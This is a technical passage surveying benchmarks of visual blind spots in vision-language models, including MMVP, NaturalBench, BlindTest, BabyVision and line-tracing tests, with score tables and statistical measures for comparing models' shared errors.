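The paper's main statistical evidence for blaming CLIP is the Pearson correlation, across the nine patterns, between CLIP's scores on MMVP-VLM and a multimodal model's scores on MMVP. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP. The paper takes this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses transfer to the models built on it.

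Nine points are too few to estimate a correlation well. Under the Fisher z approximation, the 95% interval is 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP. GPT-4V's correlation was 0.31, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.81, so the data don't establish that GPT-4V resembles CLIP less than InstructBLIP does.

Each point is also noisy. The two versions of OpenAI's CLIP in the table have the same architecture and developer, yet their scores across the nine patterns correlate at only 0.21. On colour, the 224-pixel version matched eight of 15 pairs and the 336-pixel version matched three. If LLaVA-1.5's scores correlate at 0.87 with one of these versions, they cannot correlate at more than 0.66 with the other. A result that depends this much on the choice of CLIP version is weak support for a general claim about CLIP.

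High correlations also weren't limited to models known to use CLIP. Google's Bard and Gemini had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, as high as InstructBLIP's, although Google had not disclosed that either used CLIP. The paper suggests that CLIP's limitations affect these models too. A simpler explanation is that colour is easy and orientation is hard for most vision systems. InstructBLIP isn't a clean example of a shared encoder either. *NaturalBench* (2024), a later test, lists an encoder from the EVA line for InstructBLIP and OpenAI's CLIP for LLaVA-1.5. The two encoders share a training recipe but not weights.

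Newer models' errors resemble CLIP's less. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel et al., 2026) assigned the MMVP questions to the same nine patterns and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average pair accuracy by pattern correlates at 0.38 with the scores of OpenAI's 224-pixel CLIP and at 0.25 with those of the 336-pixel version. The presence of specific features was the easiest pattern for these models, at 80%, but no CLIP-type encoder tested in 2024 scored above 26.7% on it. As far as is publicly known, most of the 11 models do not use OpenAI's CLIP, so the low correlation is not evidence that LLaVA-1.5's errors had another cause, but it does mean that the 2024 list of patterns is a poor guide to where newer models fail.

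### What the selection of pairs does to the result

MMVP's pairs come from a search for images that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encodes similarly. This puts that encoder at a disadvantage on any test made from them, and its two versions had the lowest averages of the ten encoders tested on MMVP-VLM. SigLIP may lead partly because nobody selected the images to confuse it. A fair comparison would search for pairs with each encoder separately and test every encoder on every set. If each encoder fails mostly on its own set, the blind spots are specific to each encoder's weights, but if all of them fail on every set, the cause is more likely to be the training method or the difficulty of the images.

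MMVP also can't show how common the problem is, because its 150 image pairs were chosen as likely to cause errors, and ImageNet alone contains more than a million images. LLaVA-1.5 scored low on the test but may still perform well on most photographs.

More importantly, the test has no control pairs. The researchers wanted to know whether high CLIP similarity leads to errors, but they asked the models only about pairs with high similarity. The 2023 work on captions had such a baseline. A suitable control for MMVP would ask the same questions about pairs that CLIP separates clearly, with similar objects and similarly visible differences. If LLaVA-1.5 also mixed up left-facing and right-facing dogs in those pairs, CLIP similarity would not explain its errors. If it did much better on them, there would be stronger evidence that the encoder contributes to the errors.

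Even then, the encoder would not be the only possible cause. Images with similar CLIP vectors tend to show similar scenes, which may be harder for a language model to tell apart even when it receives enough detail. Li, Koh and Du found that LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder, outperforms CLIP on pairs like these.

### Two tests with different selection rules

*Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LazyBench, which changes the questions more than the images. The researchers searched ImageNet and MMVP for pairs of images with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99. They judged the visual difference themselves instead of using DINOv2, and kept images on which GPT-4V answered a yes-or-no question wrongly. For each of the 101 images, they wrote four tasks about the same detail: a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice question, a short-answer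 question and a request for a description. In one set, for example, the yes-or-no question is whether a motorcycle racer is wearing a long-sleeved suit, and the description task is to describe the racer's outfit.

Models often described a detail correctly after getting the yes-or-no question wrong. GPT-4o answered 60.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but gave a correct description for 84.2% of the images. The corresponding figures for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 were 34.7% and 48.5%. When LLaVA-1.5 got the yes-or-no question wrong, its description was right 53% of the time. For those images at least, the encoder had probably passed on the detail, although the language model may sometimes have guessed a likely outfit or colour.

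The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. The correct answer to every yes-or-no question in LazyBench is "no", so a model that tends to agree with the question will score very badly regardless of how good its vision is. Zhao and colleagues left out the smaller LLaVA-1.5 because it tended to answer "yes" to everything. GPT-4V's yes-or-no score, 28.7%, is low partly because LazyBench uses images that GPT-4V had already failed on.

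*NaturalBench* avoids this imbalance. Its first part searches Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, for pairs of images whose captions a model mixes up. If S(i, t) is the similarity the model assigns to image i and caption t, a mismatch occurs when a wrong combination scores higher than a right one, for example when S(i₀, t₁) > S(i₀, t₀). The researchers collected mismatches from a CLIP model and from BLIP-2, a model that combines a vision encoder with a language model. They sampled about 2,000 pairs and discarded some 800 in which one caption fitted both images. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions, and two people checked each answer against the image.

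Each item has two images and two questions, and the right answer changes if either the image or the question changes. Always answering "yes" therefore never gets all four answers right. Random guessing gets all four right 6.3% of the time, and people do so 92.1% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 14.8% and GPT-4o scored 39.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 55 models tested, at 55.1%.

This selection rule has a different weakness as evidence about vision encoders. A mismatch can come from the model confusing the captions as easily as from it confusing the images. Because ChatGPT worked from captions, the questions also cover only differences that someone mentioned in writing. They leave out the kinds of detail that captions rarely state and that caption training may therefore neglect.

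An experiment in *NaturalBench* helps explain low pair scores in general. Instead of letting the model write its answer, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers for each image. They then adjusted the cut-off between the answers for each question so that the model had to answer differently for the two images. This raised LLaVA-1.5's pair accuracy from 38.6% to 86.2% and GPT-4o's from 65.0% to 94.0%.

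The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because a model that must give different answers is right half the time by chance. If LLaVA-1.5 could order the two images correctly for a share s of the questions and guessed on the rest, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.862, so s = 72%. That is still nearly twice its original score. For about a third of the questions, LLaVA-1.5's probabilities therefore favoured the right image even though it failed the pair. Forcing different answers isn't practical in normal use, because it requires knowing that the correct answers differ. But the result shows that the model repeats many answers because its preference for one answer outweighs a difference it has detected between the images. The figure for MMVP could be different, since CLIP encodes the two images in each MMVP pair almost alike.

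### Objects away from the centre

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (April 2026), Chew, Huang and colleagues describe one way in which visibly different images can get similar CLIP vectors. They tested 17 CLIP-type models on photographs in which a small object lies on, under or to one side of a table or chair. The models had to choose the best description of each image: the small object, the furniture, both, or a wrong alternative. All 17 were less accurate when the object lay under or beside the furniture than when it lay on top, near the middle of the photograph. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had the smallest drop, from 94.2% to 76.7%. SigLIP fell from 97.1% to 69.6%, and an EVA-CLIP model with 336-pixel images fell from 89.5% to 33.5%. Recent variants designed to capture finer detail had the same problem.

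An object under a chair may also be smaller or partly hidden, so the photographs alone can't show that position is the cause. The researchers therefore pasted small pictures of fixed size into a grid on a textured background, either in the central square or in the outer ring. They plot results for two OpenCLIP models, and both recognised the pictures in the outer ring less often at every size.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the encoder has information about objects near the edge of an image but loses it when it pools the patches into one summary vector. When they broke this vector down into a weighted list of concepts, "dog" appeared for a photograph with a dog in the middle but disappeared when the dog was near the edge. Maps of the last layer's attention, the weights with which each token draws on the others, showed that the [CLS] token drew mostly on the central region, while patch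 tokens also drew on the objects near the edge.

If that is right, two photographs that differ only in an object near the edge could pass the 0.95 threshold even though their patch tokens, which a LLaVA-type model receives, differ clearly. A search for blind spots in such a model should therefore compare patch tokens too, ideally position by position and from the layer that the model reads. The attention maps are only suggestive, since they show where a token draws its information from but not which details it retains. Chew and colleagues also restrict this analysis to encoders with a [CLS] token, so it does not cover SigLIP, which pools its patches differently.

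### MMVP scores since 2024

Scores on MMVP have risen a great deal since 2024, but comparing them takes care because some papers count pairs and others count questions. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (May 2025) reports 70.7% for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matches the pair accuracies that Basappa and colleagues measured for the same models in January 2026. *ResVision* (November 2026) reports about 85% for two models released this year, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Some of its scores, such as 85.67%, are possible with 300 questions but not with 150 pairs, so they must be question accuracies.

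The table shows both measures. Basappa and colleagues average over the nine patterns, so the nine viewpoint pairs together count as much as the 35 pairs on the presence of features. The figures here weight every question and every pair equally. Where a source reports only the share of questions answered correctly, the table gives the range of possible pair accuracies.

| Who answered | Source | Questions right | Pairs right |
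|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | *Eyes Wide Shut?*, 2024 | 95.7% | 91.4–95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | *Eyes Wide Shut?*, 2024 | not reported | 24.7% |
| GPT-4V | *Eyes Wide Shut?*, 2024 | not reported | 38.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Basappa and colleagues, January 2026 | 76.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Basappa and colleagues, January 2026 | 77.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Basappa and colleagues, January 2026 | 80.0% | 64.0% |
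| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basappa and colleagues, January 2026 | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | Basappa and colleagues, January 2026 | 85.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Basappa and colleagues, January 2026 | 92.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | *ResVision*, November 2026 | 85.0–85.3% | 70.0–85.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | *ResVision*, November 2026 | 85.0–85.7% | 70.0–85.7% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 255 of 300 questions correctly, as did Kimi-K3 in two of its three runs. Nearly all of GPT-4o's errors came from giving the same answer for both images in a pair. It was right on both images in 107 pairs, on one image in 41 and on neither in 2. If Kimi-K3 errs in the same way, its pair accuracy is close to 71%, and these models have made little progress on MMVP in two years. Low resolution is probably not the main limit on their scores. *ResVision*'s method, which resizes images and lets the model inspect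 parts of them, raised Kimi-K3's average on BabyVision, another visual test, from 55% to 81%, but raised its MMVP average only from 85% to 87%.

Llama 3.2 is a puzzling exception, with a pair accuracy on MMVP 14 points above GPT-4o's. On *NaturalBench*, GPT-4o did better, answering 64.4% of questions correctly for both images, compared with 55.1% for Llama 3.2. One possibility is that MMVP's images or questions, public since January 2024, were in Llama's training data. Another is that the two models are good at different things, and 150 pairs aren't enough to tell.

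The increase since LLaVA-1.5 doesn't show what caused the original failures. Developers changed encoders, image sizes, language models and training data over the same period, and any of these changes could have helped. GPT-4o and Kimi-K3 each missed about 45 questions, but they may not have missed the same ones, so their similar totals don't show that they have similar blind spots.

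## Testing with drawn figures: overlaps, crossings and counts

Visual faults are easier to isolate with figures drawn by a program than with photographs. A tester can vary one property of a figure at a time, such as the gap between two circles, and find the point at which a model starts to fail, whereas two photographs of dogs usually differ in lighting and background as well as in the direction the dogs face. The program places every line and circle, so the right answer follows from the coordinates and nobody has to label the image by hand. A model can sometimes guess the answer for a photograph from how dogs usually look, but general knowledge is little help in counting how often two random lines cross.

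Thin lines on a white canvas look unlike most of the images that vision encoders learn from, so a model may fail on them and still handle photographs well. Drawings therefore complement image pairs such as MMVP's but cannot replace them.

### The seven BlindTest tasks

The best-known test of this kind is BlindTest, which Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues introduced in *Vision language models are blind* (2024). They took the idea from eye examinations but did not use existing eye charts, partly because models could have seen them in training and partly because GPT-4o already read them very well.

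In the line-crossing task, a program draws a blue line and a red line on a square canvas with sides of C pixels, where C is 384, 768 or 1,152. Each line connects three points, at the left edge, the middle and the right edge. The program picks the height of each point at random from 12 rows and never gives both lines the same point. Let dₖ be the height of the blue line minus the height of the red line at the k-th position. The lines cross between two neighbouring positions exactly when this difference changes sign, so

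number of crossings = [d₁d₂ < 0] + [d₂d₃ < 0],

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is always 0, 1 or 2. Random heights produce one crossing about half the time, so a model that always answered "1" would score about 50% on an unselected set. To prevent this, the program keeps drawing until it has 100 images for each answer at each combination of three canvas sizes and two line widths. That makes 1,800 images, on which any constant answer scores one third.

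The two-circle task uses a magenta and a blue filled circle with the same diameter φ, which is a quarter, a fifth, a sixth or a seventh of the canvas. The gap between their edges is dφ, with d running from −0.25 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, so the centres lie (1 + d)φ apart. (The paper's appendix has 2 + d instead of 1 + d, which would leave a wide gap in every image.) The circles overlap when d is negative, touch when it is zero and are separate when it is positive. Four diameters, 16 gaps, four orientations and three canvas sizes give 768 images. The model answers two separate questions about each image, one on whether the circles are touching and one on whether they are overlapping.

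This task is less balanced than the line-crossing task. Five of the 16 gaps are negative, one is zero and ten are positive. A model that always answers "No" is right 68.75% of the time on the overlap question and 62.5% on the touching question, or 65.6% on average. The paper gives chance as 50%, which makes weak scores look better than they are.

The other five tasks are:

- **Circled letter.** A red oval surrounds one letter of "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" or a random string, and the model has to name the letter.
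- **Overlapping shapes.** Five to nine circles or pentagons interlock in two rows, like the Olympic rings, and the model has to count them.
- **Nested squares.** Two to five squares lie inside one another without touching, each with sides 75% as long as those of the square around it.
- **Rows and columns.** The model has to count both the rows and the columns of a grid, which is either empty or has a word in each cell. Both numbers must be right.
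- **Coloured paths.** A simplified underground map has four stations, and the model has to count the single-coloured paths between two of them. The answer is 1, 2 or 3.

### Scores in 2024

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four commercial models, using two wordings of each question. The table shows the models' accuracy. Circles and pentagons have separate scores, so the average covers eight rows.

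| Task | Chance, as given in the paper | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 33.33% | 41.61% | 66.94% | 43.41% | 75.36% |
| Two circles | 50.00% | 75.91% | 93.62% | 86.46% | 90.82% |
| Circled letter | 5.77% | 74.23% | 83.29% | 72.06% | 87.88% |
| Overlapping circles | 20.00% | 41.25% | 20.25% | 29.79% | 66.46% |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.00% | 20.21% | 24.17% | 1.87% | 77.71% |
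| Nested squares | 25.00% | 55.83% | 87.08% | 65.00% | 92.08% |
| Rows and columns | 4.55% | 39.58% | 39.39% | 36.17% | 74.26% |
| Coloured paths | 33.33% | 53.19% | 53.13% | 31.11% | 58.19% |
| Average | 24.00% | 50.23% | 58.48% | 45.73% | 77.84% |

The four models averaged 58.07%, far above chance but far below the paper's expected human score of 100%. The best open model of the eight tested, LLaVA-OneVision with 72 billion parameters, averaged 45.92%. GPT-4o's 75.91% on the two circles is only about ten points above the score for always answering "No".

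Accuracy rose when the figures had more space between them. As the researchers moved the overlapping shapes apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. With three extra spaces between letters, it named the circled letter correctly 95% of the time. The model therefore probably understood the questions and could count to nine. These results don't show which part of the model caused its earlier errors, because separate shapes are easier both for an encoder to represent and for a language model to count.

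Some results suggest that the encoder was not the only problem. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues report that the largest and smallest LLaVA-OneVision models use the same kind of SigLIP encoder, yet one version of the largest scored 44.71% on the circled-letter task, compared with 9.78% for the corresponding version of the smallest. They also found that, in two small models, a probe could recover the answers to two of the tasks from the encoder's output.

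Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better in 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking averaged 71.59%, against 72.75% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Alibaba's reasoning model QVQ scored 11.65 points lower than its counterpart Qwen2-VL. Worked examples didn't help either. In the two-circle test, showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet two solved images lowered its accuracy from 91.66% to 77.93%.

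### Scores since 2024

The best BlindTest scores are now about 97%. On the model card for Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 96.9% for that model and 97.0% for the related Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The card also lists 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.5% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. Qwen3.5-27B has a separate vision encoder, so having one does not in itself prevent a model from doing well on these drawings.

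Smaller models may not have caught up. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a web page that collects published scores, listed 61.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 40.2% for GPT-5 Nano in April 2026. Such scores can come from different prompts or settings, so small differences between them mean little.

The best models may have become better at BlindTest without becoming better at seeing. In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues could argue that memorization was unlikely because the tasks were new, but they also published the code that draws the images. Anyone can now use it to produce unlimited images in the same style, with the right answers attached. A model trained on them would have an advantage even if it had never seen an image from the test itself. The scores alone cannot show whether any developer did this.

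Such training doesn't always work. The BlindTest researchers fine-tuned Bunny, a small open model, on sets of 10,000 to 100,000 two-circle images. Its accuracy started at 17.1% for overlapping and 11.7% for touching, and never rose above 36.8%. Always answering "Yes" would score 31.3% and 37.5% on BlindTest's images, so Bunny may have learned little more than to say "Yes". This was one attempt with one small model, and a large developer could well do better.

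A stronger check is to try similar tasks from another source. For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) took images from the web instead of a generator. They started with about 100 examples from children's textbooks and development tests, searched for similar images, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. The 388 questions cover 22 types of task, including mazes, tangled lines, hidden differences and paper folding. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%.

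Qwen's card reports both tests for the same models:

| Model | BlindTest | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9% | 34.8%, or 44.6% with a code interpreter |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8% | 20.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is almost ten points ahead of GPT-5-mini on BlindTest but slightly behind it on BabyVision, so a high BlindTest score is evidently a poor guide to basic visual skill. The difference doesn't prove that developers trained on figures from BlindTest's generator, because BabyVision is also a harder test. It includes tasks such as mental paper folding, which take more than seeing lines clearly, and about two thirds of its questions aren't multiple choice.

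The most relevant comparison is BabyVision's "lines observation" task, which requires following curves through crossings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, but the other ten models, including Qwen3-VL-235B (7.4%), scored 11.1% or less. The scores imply that the task has only about nine questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable. On "connect the lines", a related task with about 19 questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored only 13.2%.

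BabyVision scores are also rising quickly. In June 2026, LLM Stats, another site that collects scores, listed a self-reported 68.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Because Chen and colleagues published their questions and images, later gains on BabyVision are open to the same doubt as those on BlindTest. The doubt would be easier to settle with a new generator that draws BlindTest's tasks differently, for example with curves instead of straight lines or 12 circles instead of nine. A model that had learned to see crossings and overlaps should lose little accuracy on the new images.

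### Following one line past its neighbours

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, tested whether models can stay on one line when others are nearby, a skill close to the one tested by BlindTest's path task. In their first task, Circuit Connections, wires of a single colour run from a circuit board to numbered components without crossing or overlapping. Coloured dots lie along each wire. The model has to list the dots on one wire in order and name the component at its end. An answer is right only if the whole list is right. The task has 50 images with 354 wires in total.

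Their second task, Swirl, has a single spiral with eight dots, each of a different colour. The researchers increase the density by winding the spiral more tightly, without changing the line's length, its width or the number of dots. The spiral has 1.4 to 1.8 turns at low density and 2.2 to 2.7 at high density.

The table gives accuracy without extended reasoning, averaged over three runs. The circuit scores for Kimi-K3, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.6V were calculated from the paper's error counts. The last column shows how often two runs of the same model produced the same wrong list when both failed on a Swirl image.

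| | Circuit | Swirl, low | Swirl, moderate | Swirl, high | Same wrong list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.5% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.4% | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 24.6% | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.5% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.7% |
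| Ten people | – | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 85.5% and 79.5% on BlindTest but much lower here, so success on BlindTest doesn't seem to carry over to following a line. The scoring explains part of the difference, because a model that gets each of eight steps right 90% of the time completes only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the lists. But it can't explain a score of zero at moderate density, since even 70% accuracy per step would give about 6%.

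The most common mistake in Circuit Connections, accounting for 40–54% of each model's errors, was to start on the right wire and then switch to a nearby one. An experiment by Hong and colleagues with Qwen3-VL-8B helps explain this. The model correctly listed four dots on a straight line in 100% of images. Accuracy was 98% with one parallel line beside the first, but fell to 28% with a line on each side. When the researchers removed the two extra lines but left their dots in place, accuracy returned to 99%. The drop therefore came from the extra lines, which the model could follow by mistake, rather than from clutter in general.

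InternVL3.5-8B had the same weakness, falling from 99% to 33% with two extra lines. Its encoder comes from InternVL's own series, while Qwen3-VL's started from SigLIP 2. A flaw specific to SigLIP 2's weights is therefore unlikely to explain both results. The two encoders could still share a weakness from similar training, or the problem could lie in how both language models use their encoder's output.

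Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, though most other models gained little. The 2024 finding that slow thinking doesn't help is therefore no longer true of every model. If GPT-5.4 encodes an image once and then reasons about the result, its encoder must have passed on enough information to solve the images that it got right only after reasoning. Its errors on those images without reasoning would then be use failures. OpenAI has not published the model's design, so it isn't known whether GPT-5.4 works this way.

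The repeated wrong lists show that many errors are systematic. Eight colours can appear in 40,320 orders, so two runs guessing at random would almost never give the same wrong one. But far fewer wrong orders are plausible, because once a model jumps to the next turn of the spiral, the spiral's shape largely determines which dots come next. Two unrelated models that make the same jump could therefore produce the same wrong list, and such a match would be weak evidence that they share an encoder.

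### Answers that follow expectation

World knowledge can still affect a model's answers about simple drawings. When BlindTest's images contained more than five overlapping circles, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" 99.74% of the time, probably because the arrangement resembles the Olympic rings. Its score of 20.25% is almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "5". Five of the eight open models scored exactly 20.00% on this task, which suggests that they too gave one number for every image.

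Pentagons serve as a control because no famous logo has five interlocking pentagons. With more than five pentagons, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" only 10.94% of the time. Its accuracy was still just 24.17%, hardly better than with circles. The expectation of five shapes determined which wrong answer it gave for circles, but it evidently couldn't count the pentagons either.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made small changes to familiar images, such as adding a fifth leg to a puma, a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo or an extra row to a chessboard. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the normal version.

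The average is even lower, at 11.4%, on the six categories that test counting. The seventh consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing. People also made mistakes, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

The perfect scores on unaltered images don't prove that the models counted, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without counting its legs. A counting test can address this by including images in which the expected answer is wrong and reporting how often the model gives that answer, which Vo and colleagues call the bias rate.

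Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and cut the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%, so the background evidently encourages the expected answer. But the share of answers that were wrong in some other way grew from 7% to 27%, so models often still miscounted when they stopped giving the expected number.

Expectations can also come from the image itself. In one category, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, then changed a single cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers matched the surrounding pattern. The grids were new, so the models can't have memorised them.

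Models with unrelated encoders can share errors of this kind, because they learn from much of the same text, in which pumas have four legs and the Olympic logo has five rings. A set of drawings meant to test encoders should therefore avoid familiar arrangements or include an unfamiliar version of each.

People also need to check altered images by eye, because if they disagree about whether a shape is a fifth leg, a model's answer shows little about its vision. Vo and colleagues used image generators for their animals and logos and rejected any unclear results. *CounterCount* (2026), a later test of counting in images that contradict expectations, criticises another benchmark for including ambiguous images.

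### Wording, image size and equal totals

Small changes in wording can move scores by several points. On the same two-circle images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 95.18% of the time when asked whether the circles were touching and 86.46% when asked whether they were overlapping. Claude 3 Sonnet did better on overlapping (89.58%) than on touching (83.33%). The word "touching" is slightly ambiguous, because BlindTest counts overlapping circles as touching and some people would not.

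The example answer in the prompt matters too. One of the two line-crossing prompts uses "{2}" to show the required format, and 2 is also one of the three possible answers. Most of the models did best on images with two crossings. This may be a coincidence, but using a number outside the possible range would have ruled out the example as the cause.

A model may not receive an image at the size the tester chose. LLaVA-1.5, for example, resizes every image to 336 × 336 pixels. BlindTest scales its circles with the canvas, so the small, medium and large versions of an image become almost identical after resizing. Testing a model that resizes images this way on three canvas sizes therefore can't show whether higher resolution would help. At 336 × 336 pixels, the smallest circles are 336/7 = 48 pixels in diameter and their narrowest gap is 5% of that, or 2.4 pixels, while the encoder's patches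 are 14 pixels wide.

For commercial models, the size of the image that reaches the encoder is often unknown. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran GPT-4o on its default setting, which lets OpenAI's software choose between a low-resolution version of the image and one cut into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. They found that canvas size made little difference to how the four commercial models did on the two-circle task, but that may partly reflect what the software did to the images before they reached the encoder.

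Hong and colleagues confirmed that no patch in Qwen3-VL's grid contained more than one dot of the spiral, then doubled the images from 640 to 1,280 pixels on a side. At high density, Kimi-K3 improved from 8.7% to 16.0%, and no other model changed by more than three percentage points. Low resolution is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of those failures, at least in Qwen3-VL, whose patch size is known.

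As with MMVP totals, equal BlindTest scores can hide different mistakes. On BlindTest's grids, GPT-4o scored 39.58% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 39.39%, or 209 and 208 right answers out of 528. With these totals, the two models could both have missed anywhere from 111 to 319 of the same questions. More detailed results suggest that their mistakes differ. GPT-4o counted rows correctly more often than columns (65.54% against 58.42%), while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on columns (58.50% against 52.95%). With two circles on the largest canvas, GPT-4o did best when one was above the other and worst when they lay on a diagonal, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the diagonals.

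## Measuring whether models fail on the same items

Total scores are a poor guide to whether two models make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly equal scores on BlindTest's grids, but they could be failing on different items. Comparing their mistakes requires every answer from both models and a measure that corrects for the overlap expected by chance.

### Three measures of overlap

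The simplest measure is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of questions both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. It is 0 if the models share no errors and 1 if they got exactly the same questions wrong.

Error consistency, written κ, also counts the questions that both models got right, and it corrects for the models' accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

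Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The measure κ compares observed agreement with expected agreement. A κ of 1 means the two models err on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a test of image classifiers on distorted photographs, credits the measure to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues.

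The rate of identical wrong answers is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used it because κ does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a drawing has seven circles, and one model counts five while the other counts nine, κ treats this as agreement.

If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and are both wrong on the same 20%, each is wrong alone on another 10%.

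| | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 49% |
| Only the first model right | 10% | 21% |
| Only the second model right | 10% | 21% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 9% |
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| κ | 0.52 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, and the Jaccard overlap is 20 / (20 + 10 + 10) = 0.50. These figures are imprecise on a small test. With 150 items, the number of pairs in MMVP, the 95% interval for this κ is about 0.37 to 0.68.

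A Jaccard figure means little without the models' accuracies. Two models with independent errors have an overlap of about 0.05 if each is 90% right, but 0.43 if each is 40% right. κ removes this effect, but it can reach 1 only if the models are equally accurate. If one model is 90% right and the other 60%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker model also misses every question that the better one misses.

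Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice text question gave the same wrong answer, using questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

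Random picks are a baseline that is easy to exceed, because models give some wrong answers more often than others. In BlindTest's images with no line crossings, the possible wrong answers are 1 and 2. If two models each answer "1" in 90% of their errors, they will give the same wrong answer 82% of the time when both are wrong (0.9² + 0.1²), even if nothing about the individual images links their errors. A better baseline calculates expected agreement from how often each model gives each wrong answer. The measure is useless on yes-or-no questions, because they have only one possible wrong answer.

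A very high rate of agreement can still indicate that two models are closely related. Two of Meta's models on HELM, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues point out that the vision model builds on the related text model. Multimodal models can therefore inherit errors from their language model as well as their encoder, and a study of shared encoders has to separate these two sources.

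### Scoring image pairs as pairs

For a test like MMVP, counting single questions instead of pairs can reverse the result. Suppose two language models share an encoder that gives identical vectors to photographs of a dog facing left and a dog facing right, so each model has to give the same answer for both. If one answers "left" twice and the other answers "right" twice, both fail the pair, but they never miss the same question. Over many such pairs, κ calculated from single questions would be −1, the lowest possible value, even though the models have the same blind spot.

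Scoring by pair avoids this problem, because both models then fail the same item. A tester can still use the answers to individual questions to see whether the models also default to the same answer. If they do, that preference is more likely to come from the language models or their training data than from the encoder.

If a model's answers vary between runs, κ can be calculated from the share of runs in which it gets each image right, instead of a single "right" or "wrong". *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared models with groups of people in the same way, using the share of people who got each image right. It also used the average κ between pairs of people as the ceiling for any model. For two models, the natural ceiling is the κ between repeated runs of the same model, since one model can hardly match another more closely than it matches itself.

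### Shared failures in commercial models

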